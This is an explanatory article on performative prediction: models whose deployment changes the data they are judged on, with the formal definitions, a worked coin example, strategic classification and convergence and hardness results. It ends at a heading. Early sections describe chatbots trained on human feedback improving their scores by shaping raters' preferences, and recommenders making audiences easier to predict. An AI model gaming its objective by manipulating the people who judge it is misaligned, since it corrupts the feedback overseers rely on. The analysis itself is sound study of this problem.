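# Specifying Objectives for AI Systems That Change Their Own Deployment Environment

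## What does it mean for an AI system to change the environment it is judged in?

Designers train an AI system to raise or lower a quantity called its objective, such as the share of correct predictions or the score that human raters give an answer. They choose and test that objective before release, on data they already have. After release, the system's outputs can change its deployment environment, which is the data, situations and people it encounters in use. A system that did well in the old environment may then do badly in the new one, or do well for reasons nobody wanted.

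*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a bank whose statistical model marks a loan applicant as a likely defaulter. The bank therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet and default more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 percent of a group would default at the ordinary rate, but the model, misled by a bad year, predicts 15 percent. The bank raises the group's rate, and 15 percent then default. An auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes would find a perfect match, but could not tell from the loan book that a third of those defaults would not have happened at the ordinary rate. Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of prediction performative because deploying the model changes the data it is then tested on.

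A recommender system, the software that picks which videos or articles a person sees, is a looser version of the same loop. Suppose its designers measure it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that accuracy can rise either because the predictions get better or because the audience becomes easier to predict. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and leave behind people with extreme views. Individual readers may change too, since exposure to a fake news story makes people judge it more accurate, and presumably more interesting. Experiments are needed to measure how much real feeds change their audiences in these ways.

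A chatbot can influence the people who judge it. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare answers, developers fit a reward model (a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a human judge) to their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high scores. If users' reactions after release feed the next round of training, the chatbot's earlier answers have helped shape the preferences used to judge its later ones. Krueger and colleagues saw this difficulty in any training on human feedback, because a system can improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

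### The assumption of a fixed source of data

The basic recipe of machine learning, supervised learning, leaves no room for such loops. It starts from examples z = (x, y), where x holds the features of a case (an applicant's income and repayment history, say) and y the outcome (default or no default). A model is a rule that turns features into a prediction, and its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers inside the rule. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is on one example, for instance by squaring the gap between prediction and outcome. A distribution D gives the probability of each possible example. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest risk, which is the average loss over that distribution:

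Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

The parameters θ appear in the loss but not in D, so the bank's choice of model doesn't change what sort of borrowers apply or how often they default. Practitioners usually also assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that every example comes from the same D and none affects another. This assumption justifies the ordinary way of testing a model, in which developers measure the loss on held-back data and treat it as a forecast of performance in use. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) calls this setup a "static description of the world". The assumption is harmless for a model that sorts galaxies by shape, because galaxies don't respond to their labels.

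Describing systems that act over many steps requires a second set of terms. A state is the situation an agent faces at a given moment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and a reward is a number that scores each step. A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies the states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

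An MDP lets an agent influence its environment, since its actions change the state. In the standard version, though, the transition probabilities and reward function don't depend on which policy the designers release.

### Data, situations and judges

Deploying an AI system can change the data a model is tested on, the situations an agent meets or the rules that govern them, and the preferences of the people who judge the system. A single product can cause all of these changes at once, but each undermines an objective in a different way, and correcting the objective for one may not correct it for the others.

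When a model changes the data, its test score no longer shows how well it will perform once deployed. A new model's prediction loss on the bank's loans from last year measures how it would have done among borrowers whose interest rates the old model set. A fair comparison of two candidates would need the data that each would produce, but the bank observes this only for the model it deploys. Low loss can also come from either learning or steering, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Learning fits patterns already present in current data, while steering moves the population toward data on which errors are small. A lender that pushed every doubtful borrower into default would forecast defaults very well, and an objective based only on accuracy would not penalize it for doing so.

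Changing the situation is usually an agent's job. A warehouse robot, for example, has to move boxes. The designer therefore can't forbid all influence, and has to specify which changes count as doing the task and which count as damage or cheating. Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable, in real settings, to put a value on every possible strategy and side effect.

A system can also change the rules that determine what its actions lead to. Suppose a navigation service correctly works out that a back road saves ten minutes, then sends thousands of drivers there and the road clogs. An MDP fitted to traffic from before the launch doesn't account for the service's effect on traffic. Even if rewarding early arrival is exactly what everyone wants, the policy is wrong because taking the back road no longer gets drivers there early.

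When an AI system changes its users' preferences, it also changes the standard by which they judge it. Suppose a user wants short factual answers, spends months with a chatbot that flatters, and comes to prefer flattery. The chatbot got worse by the user's original standard but improved by the later one. In the bank and back road examples, people can at least agree afterwards on what happened, because what counts as a default is the same at any interest rate. Collecting more ratings from this user does not settle which standard to use, because each rating reflects the standard the user held that day. Designers also can't treat every change of mind as a harm. Krueger and colleagues note that people also revise their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence, and do not want systems to prevent that.

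### Change the system causes and change it does not

Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Data also shift for unrelated reasons. Their example is a crash-prediction model trained on summer driving and then used on snowy roads, where the model did not cause the change in conditions.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, make the same distinction using a hospital. An ageing population changes which patients arrive, whatever software the hospital runs. A system for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, may also change the pattern of arrivals through its decisions. In that case the mix of patients changes but the relation between symptoms and illness does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and outcomes.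 It occurs when a model flags patients likely to return to hospital after discharge and staff give them extra care, so that the same features no longer lead to the same outcome.

A shift is self-caused if the data would not have changed had the system stayed switched off. This is hard to determine, because an operator only sees what happened with the system running. The distinction matters because the usual response to any shift is retraining, which means fitting a new model to data collected while earlier models were in use. Retraining can handle a shift caused by snow, because the winter data include winter roads and the new model does not cause more snow. When the model causes the shift, each new version may cause another. Perdomo and colleagues describe how practitioners come to see this cycle as a cat-and-mouse game.

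Self-caused shift can also be the system's purpose. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the driver brakes and avoids the collision, the warning counts as false. Similarly, the better the follow-up care works, the more often the readmission model's high-risk forecasts turn out to be wrong. Fybish and Susnjak compare that model with one that estimates a patient's chance of dying. Doctors who see a high estimate may withdraw life-saving treatment and switch to supportive care. If the patient then dies, the forecast counts as correct.

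The mortality model would rank above the collision warning in an audit of accuracy. A more precise measure of accuracy would not help, because accuracy does not measure whether anybody survives. Krueger and colleagues propose to distinguish good shift from bad by asking whether the change serves the designers' intended goal, which would count fewer collisions as good and manipulated news readers as bad. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody can state the goal separately from the score, which is the hard part of writing an objective.

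### The idea before machine learning

Social scientists knew about this problem long before computers made many predictions about people. In 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, depositors at a sound bank hear a rumour that it is insolvent and make the rumour true by queuing to withdraw their money. Forecasts of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not change its orbit. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. The exclusion left many of those workers little choice but to break strikes, and the unionists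 then cited the strikebreaking as evidence for their view. In a footnote, Merton uses the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prophecy that changes behaviour in a way that makes it fail.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, formally answered Morgenstern's pessimism. If R(p) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast p, the forecast comes true when R(p) = p. Both papers showed that at least one such p exists if outcomes stay within bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For example, a candidate might get 30 percent of the vote after a forecast of zero, and gain half a point for every point in the forecast because voters like a winner. A forecast of 60 percent would then come true, but a forecast of 40 percent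 would produce a vote of 50 percent. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find a forecast that comes true, the forecaster must know R in full, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can efficiently learn predictions that agree with the outcomes they influence, on average and within chosen groups, even when R is not continuous. Perdomo also found that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

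In the 1970s the problem came up again in economic policy. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" if the authorities use it as a means of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Goodhart had monetary policy in mind, and recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that relationships broke down most for the measures of money that the authorities had chosen as targets. A year after the conference, Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* how such a breakdown can happen. Economists estimated from past data how households and firms behave, then simulated new policies as if that behaviour would stay the same. But people choose their behaviour in light of the policy they expect. For example, past data may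 show output rising with inflation because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. Once a government makes higher inflation permanent, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Lucas concluded that such comparisons of policies are invalid however well the model fitted the past.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to finance. *An engine, not a camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) argues that financial models themselves influence the markets they describe. The evidence came from his earlier work with Yuval Millo on the Chicago options exchange between 1973 and 1987. Brisset, who questions their conclusion, summarises it as the claim that the standard formula for pricing options succeeded partly because traders used it to anticipate prices. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes the reverse, in which using a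 model undermines the model's own assumptions. Little of this work reached machine learning, even as its models came into use in lending and news. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea there by replacing the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

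## How can a model be judged on data that its own deployment produces?

The bank's distribution map D(θ) describes who applies, what finances they report and how often they default once the bank uses θ to set interest rates. The definition doesn't specify why the data change. Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) causally, as the data one would see after intervening to deploy the model. They generally assume that the developer doesn't know the map in advance.

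With the map in hand, the old definition of risk needs one substitution. Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear twice in the risk because they affect both the predictions and the examples on which those predictions are scored. To separate these effects, Perdomo and colleagues define a decoupled risk, Risk(θ, D(φ)), in which one model φ produces the data and another model θ makes the predictions. An ordinary test before release measures this decoupled risk. For example, when a new model is scored on last year's loans, φ is the model that was in use last year.

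Two standards for a good model follow. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every θ.

In words, no other model beats it on the data it produced. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

Here each alternative model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce, and the optimal model has the lowest performative risk. The two conditions differ only in the last D.

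### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin-flip example simple enough to solve by hand. The coin comes in two types, X = +1 and X = −1, and the outcome Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's bias apart from any effect of the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the true probability.

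Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. If the model forecasts an even chance of heads for both types (θ = 0), coins of type +1 land heads 70 percent of the time and coins of type −1 do so 30 percent of the time. Raising θ pushes these probabilities further apart, by a fifth as much as the forecasts move, so the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling.

The loss is the squared gap between outcome and forecast, which expands to

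(Y − ½ − θX)² = (Y − ½)² − 2θX(Y − ½) + θ²X².

Since Y − ½ is either ½ or −½, the first term is always ¼. Since X² = 1, the last term is θ². In the middle term, Y − ½ averages (μ + εθ)X for a given type of coin, so the whole term averages −2θ(μ + εθ). Adding the three and collecting the powers of θ gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

If some other model φ had produced the data, the coin's bias would be μ + εφ, and the risk of θ would be ¼ − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ². This risk is lowest at θ = μ + εφ, which is the model a developer gets by retraining on φ's data.

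A developer who ignores feedback fits the model to tosses made under the even forecast and gets θ = μ = 0.2. A stable model must be the best fit to the tosses made under its own forecast, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model minimizes the performative risk, PR(θ), whose slope, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. With these values of μ and ε, PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². The model that ignores feedback therefore has a risk of 0.25 − 0.08 + 0.024 = 0.194, the stable model has a risk of 0.25 − 0.1 + 0.0375 = 0.1875, and the optimal model has a risk of 0.25 − 0.1333 + 0.0667 = 0.1833.

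| Model | θ | Forecast of heads, type +1 | Actual chance once deployed | Performative risk | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.267 |

The test before release misjudges even the simplest of these models. On tosses made under the even forecast, θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.21, but its loss falls to 0.194 once it is deployed, because its forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the feedback runs the other way, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be empty, the test understates the loss. With ε = −0.2, the loss is still 0.21 in the test but 0.226 in use.

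Retraining each model on the data from the last one, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, applies the rule "next θ = 0.2 + 0.2 × current θ". Starting from 0, the developer gets 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. Retraining converges in the coin example, but it can fail to converge when the feedback is stronger or the loss function has a different shape.

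### Why the stable and optimal models differ

Suppose the developer starts with the optimal model and then retrains as usual. Type +1 now lands heads 76.7 percent of the time against a forecast of 83.3 percent, so the model seems to exaggerate. The best fit to these tosses is θ = 0.267, which lowers the loss on them from 0.183 to 0.179. But the milder forecast also makes the coin less lopsided, and the loss after deployment rises to 0.186. Another round of retraining raises it to 0.187, and it eventually settles at the stable model's 0.1875. Each round increases the loss in use, even though the developer always chooses the model with the lowest loss on the latest data.

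A model is therefore stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produces. To be optimal, it must do at least as well on that data as any other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce. The optimal forecast is wrong by nearly seven percentage points, and it scores best only because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

Stability and optimality also require different evidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a developer can check stability by collecting data under the current model, finding the best model for those data, and seeing whether it does any better than the current one. They compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point provide no evidence against the model, even where a better model exists. No similar check works for optimality, because a developer has data only from the models it has deployed.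 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is a property of one model, whereas certifying an optimum means comparing it with every other candidate on data that only that candidate's deployment would produce.

If every model produces the same data, the stable model, the optimal model and the ordinary best fit are all the same, which is why supervised learning didn't need to distinguish them. When the data depend on the model, neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, although an optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one.

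### People who change their features

In the coin example, the forecast changes the outcome but not the feature. Strategic classification usually describes the opposite case, in which people change their features to get a better decision and the outcome does not change. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

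Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for any set of features x. Contestant sees the rule and may replace x with x′ at a cost c(x, x′), choosing x′ to maximize f(x′) − c(x, x′). Changing a rejection to an acceptance raises f by 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants f's answer for the altered features to match the correct answer for the original ones.

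Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs 0.04. A classifier fitted to old data would accept anyone with more than 100 books, so any family with at least 52 could buy its way in for less than 2. If the school requires 150 books, buying enough to qualify is worthwhile only for families that already own at least 101, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. The 150-book rule would look far too strict on the old data, and it works only because families buy books in response.

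Perdomo and colleagues turn this game into a distribution map. Each person in a baseline population has features x and outcome y, and changes x to the x′ that maximizes benefit minus cost. The resulting pairs (x′, y) form the distribution D(θ). In their credit simulation, the applicant's benefit falls in proportion to the default score θ·x′, and the cost of a change is its squared size divided by 2ε. Setting the slope of benefit minus cost to zero gives x′ = x − εθ, so applicants shift each feature in the direction opposite to the sign of the bank's weight on it, and shift it further when ε is larger. The baseline was 18,357 real credit records with ten features. Applicants in the simulation could alter three of these: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. They could not alter the others, such as age.

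In economics, a Stackelberg game is one in which one player commits first and the other responds. The bank's best first move is the classifier with the lowest loss after applicants adapt, which is the performative optimum. A bank that only retrains after each wave of adaptation is looking for a stable model instead.

The special case gets its precision from strong assumptions, namely that everyone knows the classifier, calculates perfectly and responds in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the conclusions can be fragile, since stable models may cease to exist as soon as some fraction of people doesn't act strategically. The special case also assumes that the outcome stays fixed when people change their features, which is doubtful. An applicant who pays down a credit card to please the bank may become less likely to default, in which case the change is a real improvement and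 the bank should reward it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this is hard to find out because the bank sees the new features at once but may wait years to see who defaults.

### When the history of deployments matters

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map D(θ) has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, whatever the bank deployed in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the formalism doesn't specify how long people take to respond, only that their data eventually settles into D(θ) and stays there until the next model is deployed. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation app. Li and Wai (2021) point out in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* that a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history.

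Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map. If d is the distribution of data in the last round and the institution now deploys θ, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

In Markov decision process terms, the state is the current data distribution d and the action is the choice of model θ. In one of their examples, the next distribution d′ is a mixture of the old population and the response to the new model, d′ = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ). The original framework is the case δ = 1, where the next distribution depends only on the new model.

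With a smaller δ, the coin responds to a new model more gradually. If δ = ½, each round closes half of the remaining distance to D(θ). When the stable model, θ = 0.25, is deployed on a coin that has so far had only even forecasts, type +1 lands heads 72.5 percent of the time in the first round, then 73.8 and 74.4 percent, approaching 75. The loss starts at 0.200, above the 0.194 that the model ignoring feedback eventually achieves, and falls towards 0.1875. A developer who checked for stability after one round would find that θ = 0.225 fits the data better and would replace the stable model before the coin had fully responded to it.

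Brown and colleagues define stability and optimality in this setting by where a population ends up if the institution never changes its model. A distribution d_θ is a fixed point for θ if Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ, meaning that people have finished adapting. A model and its fixed point form a stable pair if no other model does better on that distribution. The optimal model has the lowest long-run loss, Risk(θ, d_θ). This standard ignores everything that happens before the population reaches d_θ, and in lending that may take years.

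Judging a model by its long-run loss also requires that the data settle into one distribution under that model, whatever the starting population. Brown and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that any two different populations grow more alike with every round under the same model. Without such an assumption, the data can alternate between two distributions even when the model never changes, and the long-run loss may be undefined. Permanent damage causes a related problem. Suppose a harsh lending model drives some borrowers into default and they never apply for a loan again. The data that a lenient model produces then depend on whether the bank deployed it before or after the harsh one, so no single number measures how good the lenient model is.

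A model can also treat people unequally when some of them respond to older versions of it than others do. In a simulation with the same credit records, Brown and colleagues divided the population into three groups that responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. At a moderate strength of response, with retraining every round, the best-informed group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the worst-informed, although all three groups started out identical. The gap then closed. Its size depends on how the simulation sets the response, and Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists. They suggest reading their guarantees as conditional on the world not reacting too sharply.

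*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) allows for drift that no model causes by writing the distribution at time t as (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t, where P_t is the outside world's contribution and α_t is its share. If half of the tosses come from an outside coin that no forecast affects, and that coin's bias rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the stable θ moves from 0.222 to 0.278. No fixed model can stay stable under such drift, so Lee and Zrnic add up how far a developer's successive models fall short of the stable or optimal model at each time.

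Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the assumptions about how people respond and let each round's data depend in any way on every model deployed so far. They call a sequence of models performatively stable if its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model on the same data, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the rounds accumulate. This definition applies even if the population never settles. But it scores the single model on data that the actual sequence produced, rather than on the data that would have resulted from deploying the single model from the start, so it extends stability, but not optimality, to settings where data depends on past models.

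## When does repeated retraining settle down?

In the coin example, each round of retraining removed four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if changes to the model shift the data little enough and the loss has a suitable shape. Their condition combines one number describing the population with two describing the loss.

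The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and W₁ is the "earth mover's distance" between the two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work (amount times distance carried) needed to turn one heap into the other. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 switches 2 percent of the tosses between tails (0) and heads (1), which are a distance of 1 apart, so W₁ is 0.02 and ε is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

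A loss is γ-strongly convex if its slope along any direction in θ rises by at least γ per unit moved in that direction. It is β-smooth if its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β when either θ or the example z moves by one unit. By the theorem, if εβ/γ is below 1, repeated risk minimization converges from any starting model to the only stable model.

To see why, suppose a developer could deploy either of two models that lie a distance d apart, and then retrain. By sensitivity, the two resulting sets of data differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slopes of the average loss on those two sets, measured at the same θ, differ by at most βεd. The model retrained on one set lies at the bottom of that set's loss curve, where the slope is zero, so the other curve has a slope of at most βεd at that point. Strong convexity makes a curve's slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance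 from its bottom. The bottom of the other curve, which is where the other retrained model lies, can therefore be at most εβd/γ away. Writing G(θ) for the model that retraining produces from θ's data, this gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

A rule is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1. Banach proved that applying such a rule repeatedly leads to the single point it leaves unchanged, which here is the stable model. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, as in the worked example. Convergence slows as the factor nears 1. If each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by exactly this factor, reducing that distance by 99 percent takes 3 rounds at a factor of 0.2, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

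Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road, and that the actual delay is 40 − 1.5θ because drivers avoid the road when the forecast delay is long. A forecast of 16 minutes would come true. But with squared loss, εβ/γ is 1.5, and an app that starts at 17 minutes will then forecast 14.5, 18.25 and 12.6, moving further from 16 each time.

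Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. In a counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is linear in θ, and its slope has the same sign as the last deployed model. The loss is therefore lowest at the end of the allowed range with the opposite sign, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts at exactly 0. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity generally just makes training faster.

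### An outcome that jumps at a threshold

The theorem also fails if a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data. Farina and Perdomo adapt another example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1 and the loss is (z − θ)². The outcome z is 1 if θ is at most ½, and 0 otherwise. For example, θ could be a pupil's forecast chance of graduating, where pupils with a forecast of ½ or less get help and always graduate, while those with a higher forecast are neglected and never do.

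No forecast is stable here. Any forecast θ up to ½ produces the outcome 1, so the best fit to the resulting data is 1, while any higher forecast produces the outcome 0, so the best fit is 0. A developer who retrains on the latest data therefore alternates between forecasting 0 and 1, and each of these forecasts is as wrong as possible.

A developer who keeps all the data does much better. Under squared loss, the best fit to a set of outcomes is their average, so each new forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from a forecast of 0, the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the third round, the forecast is ½ when the round number t is odd and ½ + 1/(2(t − 1)) when t is even.

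| Round | Forecast, latest data only | Loss | Forecast, all data so far | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.255 |

The loss approaches 0.25, the lowest performative risk any forecast can have in this example. The outcomes never settle, but each new one moves the forecast less because it is a smaller share of the data.

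Institutions create jumps of this kind when they act on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo's real example is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which gave schools an estimate of each pupil's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software added a margin of about 0.03 to the estimate and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 0.785. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. Two pupils with almost identical records could therefore get different treatment, and if the treatment worked, their chances of graduating would differ too.

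The evidence for that difference is weak, though Farina and Perdomo treat it as an empirical finding. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils whose adjusted scores fell within 0.01 of the cutoff. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did.

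Even if the label worked, a jump for each pupil near the cutoff would not necessarily make D(θ) jump for the whole population. When pupils' scores are well spread out, a small change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the overall data change gradually. The map jumps when many people share nearly the same score, as everyone does in the one-forecast example. Cutoffs are a good reason to doubt that a real map has low sensitivity, but they don't prove that it is discontinuous.

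### Stable models that are hard to find

If the map is sensitive in the technical sense but εβ/γ is above 1, a stable model still exists as long as the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within bounds. Retraining may not reach it, though some other method might. In the traffic example, which has only one parameter, trial and error would soon find the 16-minute forecast.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that computing a stable model, even approximately, is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. The problem therefore probably has no fast method in general, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. The best-known example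 is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. "Hard" means that a fast algorithm for stable models would also yield fast algorithms for Nash equilibria and every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof encodes a hard problem in a population's response to a model. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the model θ and a data point z, and that deploying θ produces the point z = g(θ). Retraining then returns g(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of g, meaning a point that g leaves unchanged. Let T be any rule whose fixed points are hard to find, and let g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) for some small λ. Then g has the same fixed points as T, but because λ is small, g moves each model only slightly and its sensitivity is barely above 1.

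The smaller λ is, the more accurately one must solve the stability problem to learn anything about T. Just above the threshold, the hardness result therefore applies only to very accurate solutions, and Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for less accurate ones. For rough solutions, hardness begins at some fixed distance above 1. Some methods learn about the population only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining returns. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproven belief about PPAD, that in the worst case every such method needs a number of retraining steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

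These are worst cases, and a real population need not respond so awkwardly. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in the standard version of strategic classification, and they suspect it may be easier.

### Choosing among several models at random

A stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution use a mixture of models. For each prediction, the institution draws a model at random from the mixture, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if its average loss is no higher than that of any single model on the same pooled data. In the threshold example, an even mixture of ½ and a forecast just above ½ produces equal numbers of ones and zeros. The best single forecast for those outcomes is ½, and its loss is only slightly lower than the mixture's.

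Farina and Perdomo found a general recipe for such mixtures in online learning, where an algorithm picks a model each round and then sees the data. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. It has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero for any sequence of data. Retraining on the latest data fails this test in the threshold example, where it loses 1 per round, while a constant forecast of ½ would have lost 0.25 per round on the same outcomes. Retraining on all data so far has no regret whenever the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded.

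They prove that if an institution runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then mixes the T models equally, the mixture's expected shortfall from perfect stability is at most the regret divided by T. The proof is short because the no-regret guarantee already covers an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the model can't do anything worse than that adversary, so the theorem needs no assumption about the distribution map. The rest of the proof shows that chance variation in the samples cancels out on average. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and roughly in proportion to 1/T for strongly convex losses.

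The theorem also applies to several firms whose models affect each other's data, such as the makers of competing navigation apps. Earlier convergence conditions for that case became harder to meet with every added firm. Farina and Perdomo's version requires only that each firm run a no-regret algorithm on its own losses.

A mixture has drawbacks that a single model doesn't. Two identical loan applicants may get different decisions because the bank drew different models for them, which a regulator might not accept. The guarantee also holds only on average across the mixture, so each model may fit its own data badly, as the forecast of ½ does in the threshold example.

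Reaching a stable mixture this way can also take an impractical number of deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their procedure deploys a model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, uses that slope to rule out some of the candidate models, and picks the next model from the rest. At the end it calculates each deployed model's weight in the mixture. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated shortfall η, it needs about d × log(1/η) deployments. For ten parameters and η = 0.001, that is roughly 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million at the 1/√T rate. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better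 in the worst case when η is small. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the institution can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in this mixture, using the same weights.

These results apply to small models better than to large ones. A neural network with billions of parameters would need more deployments than any company could make. A neural network's loss is also not convex in its parameters, and Farina and Perdomo give a nonconvex example in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼.

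### When part of the target does not depend on the model

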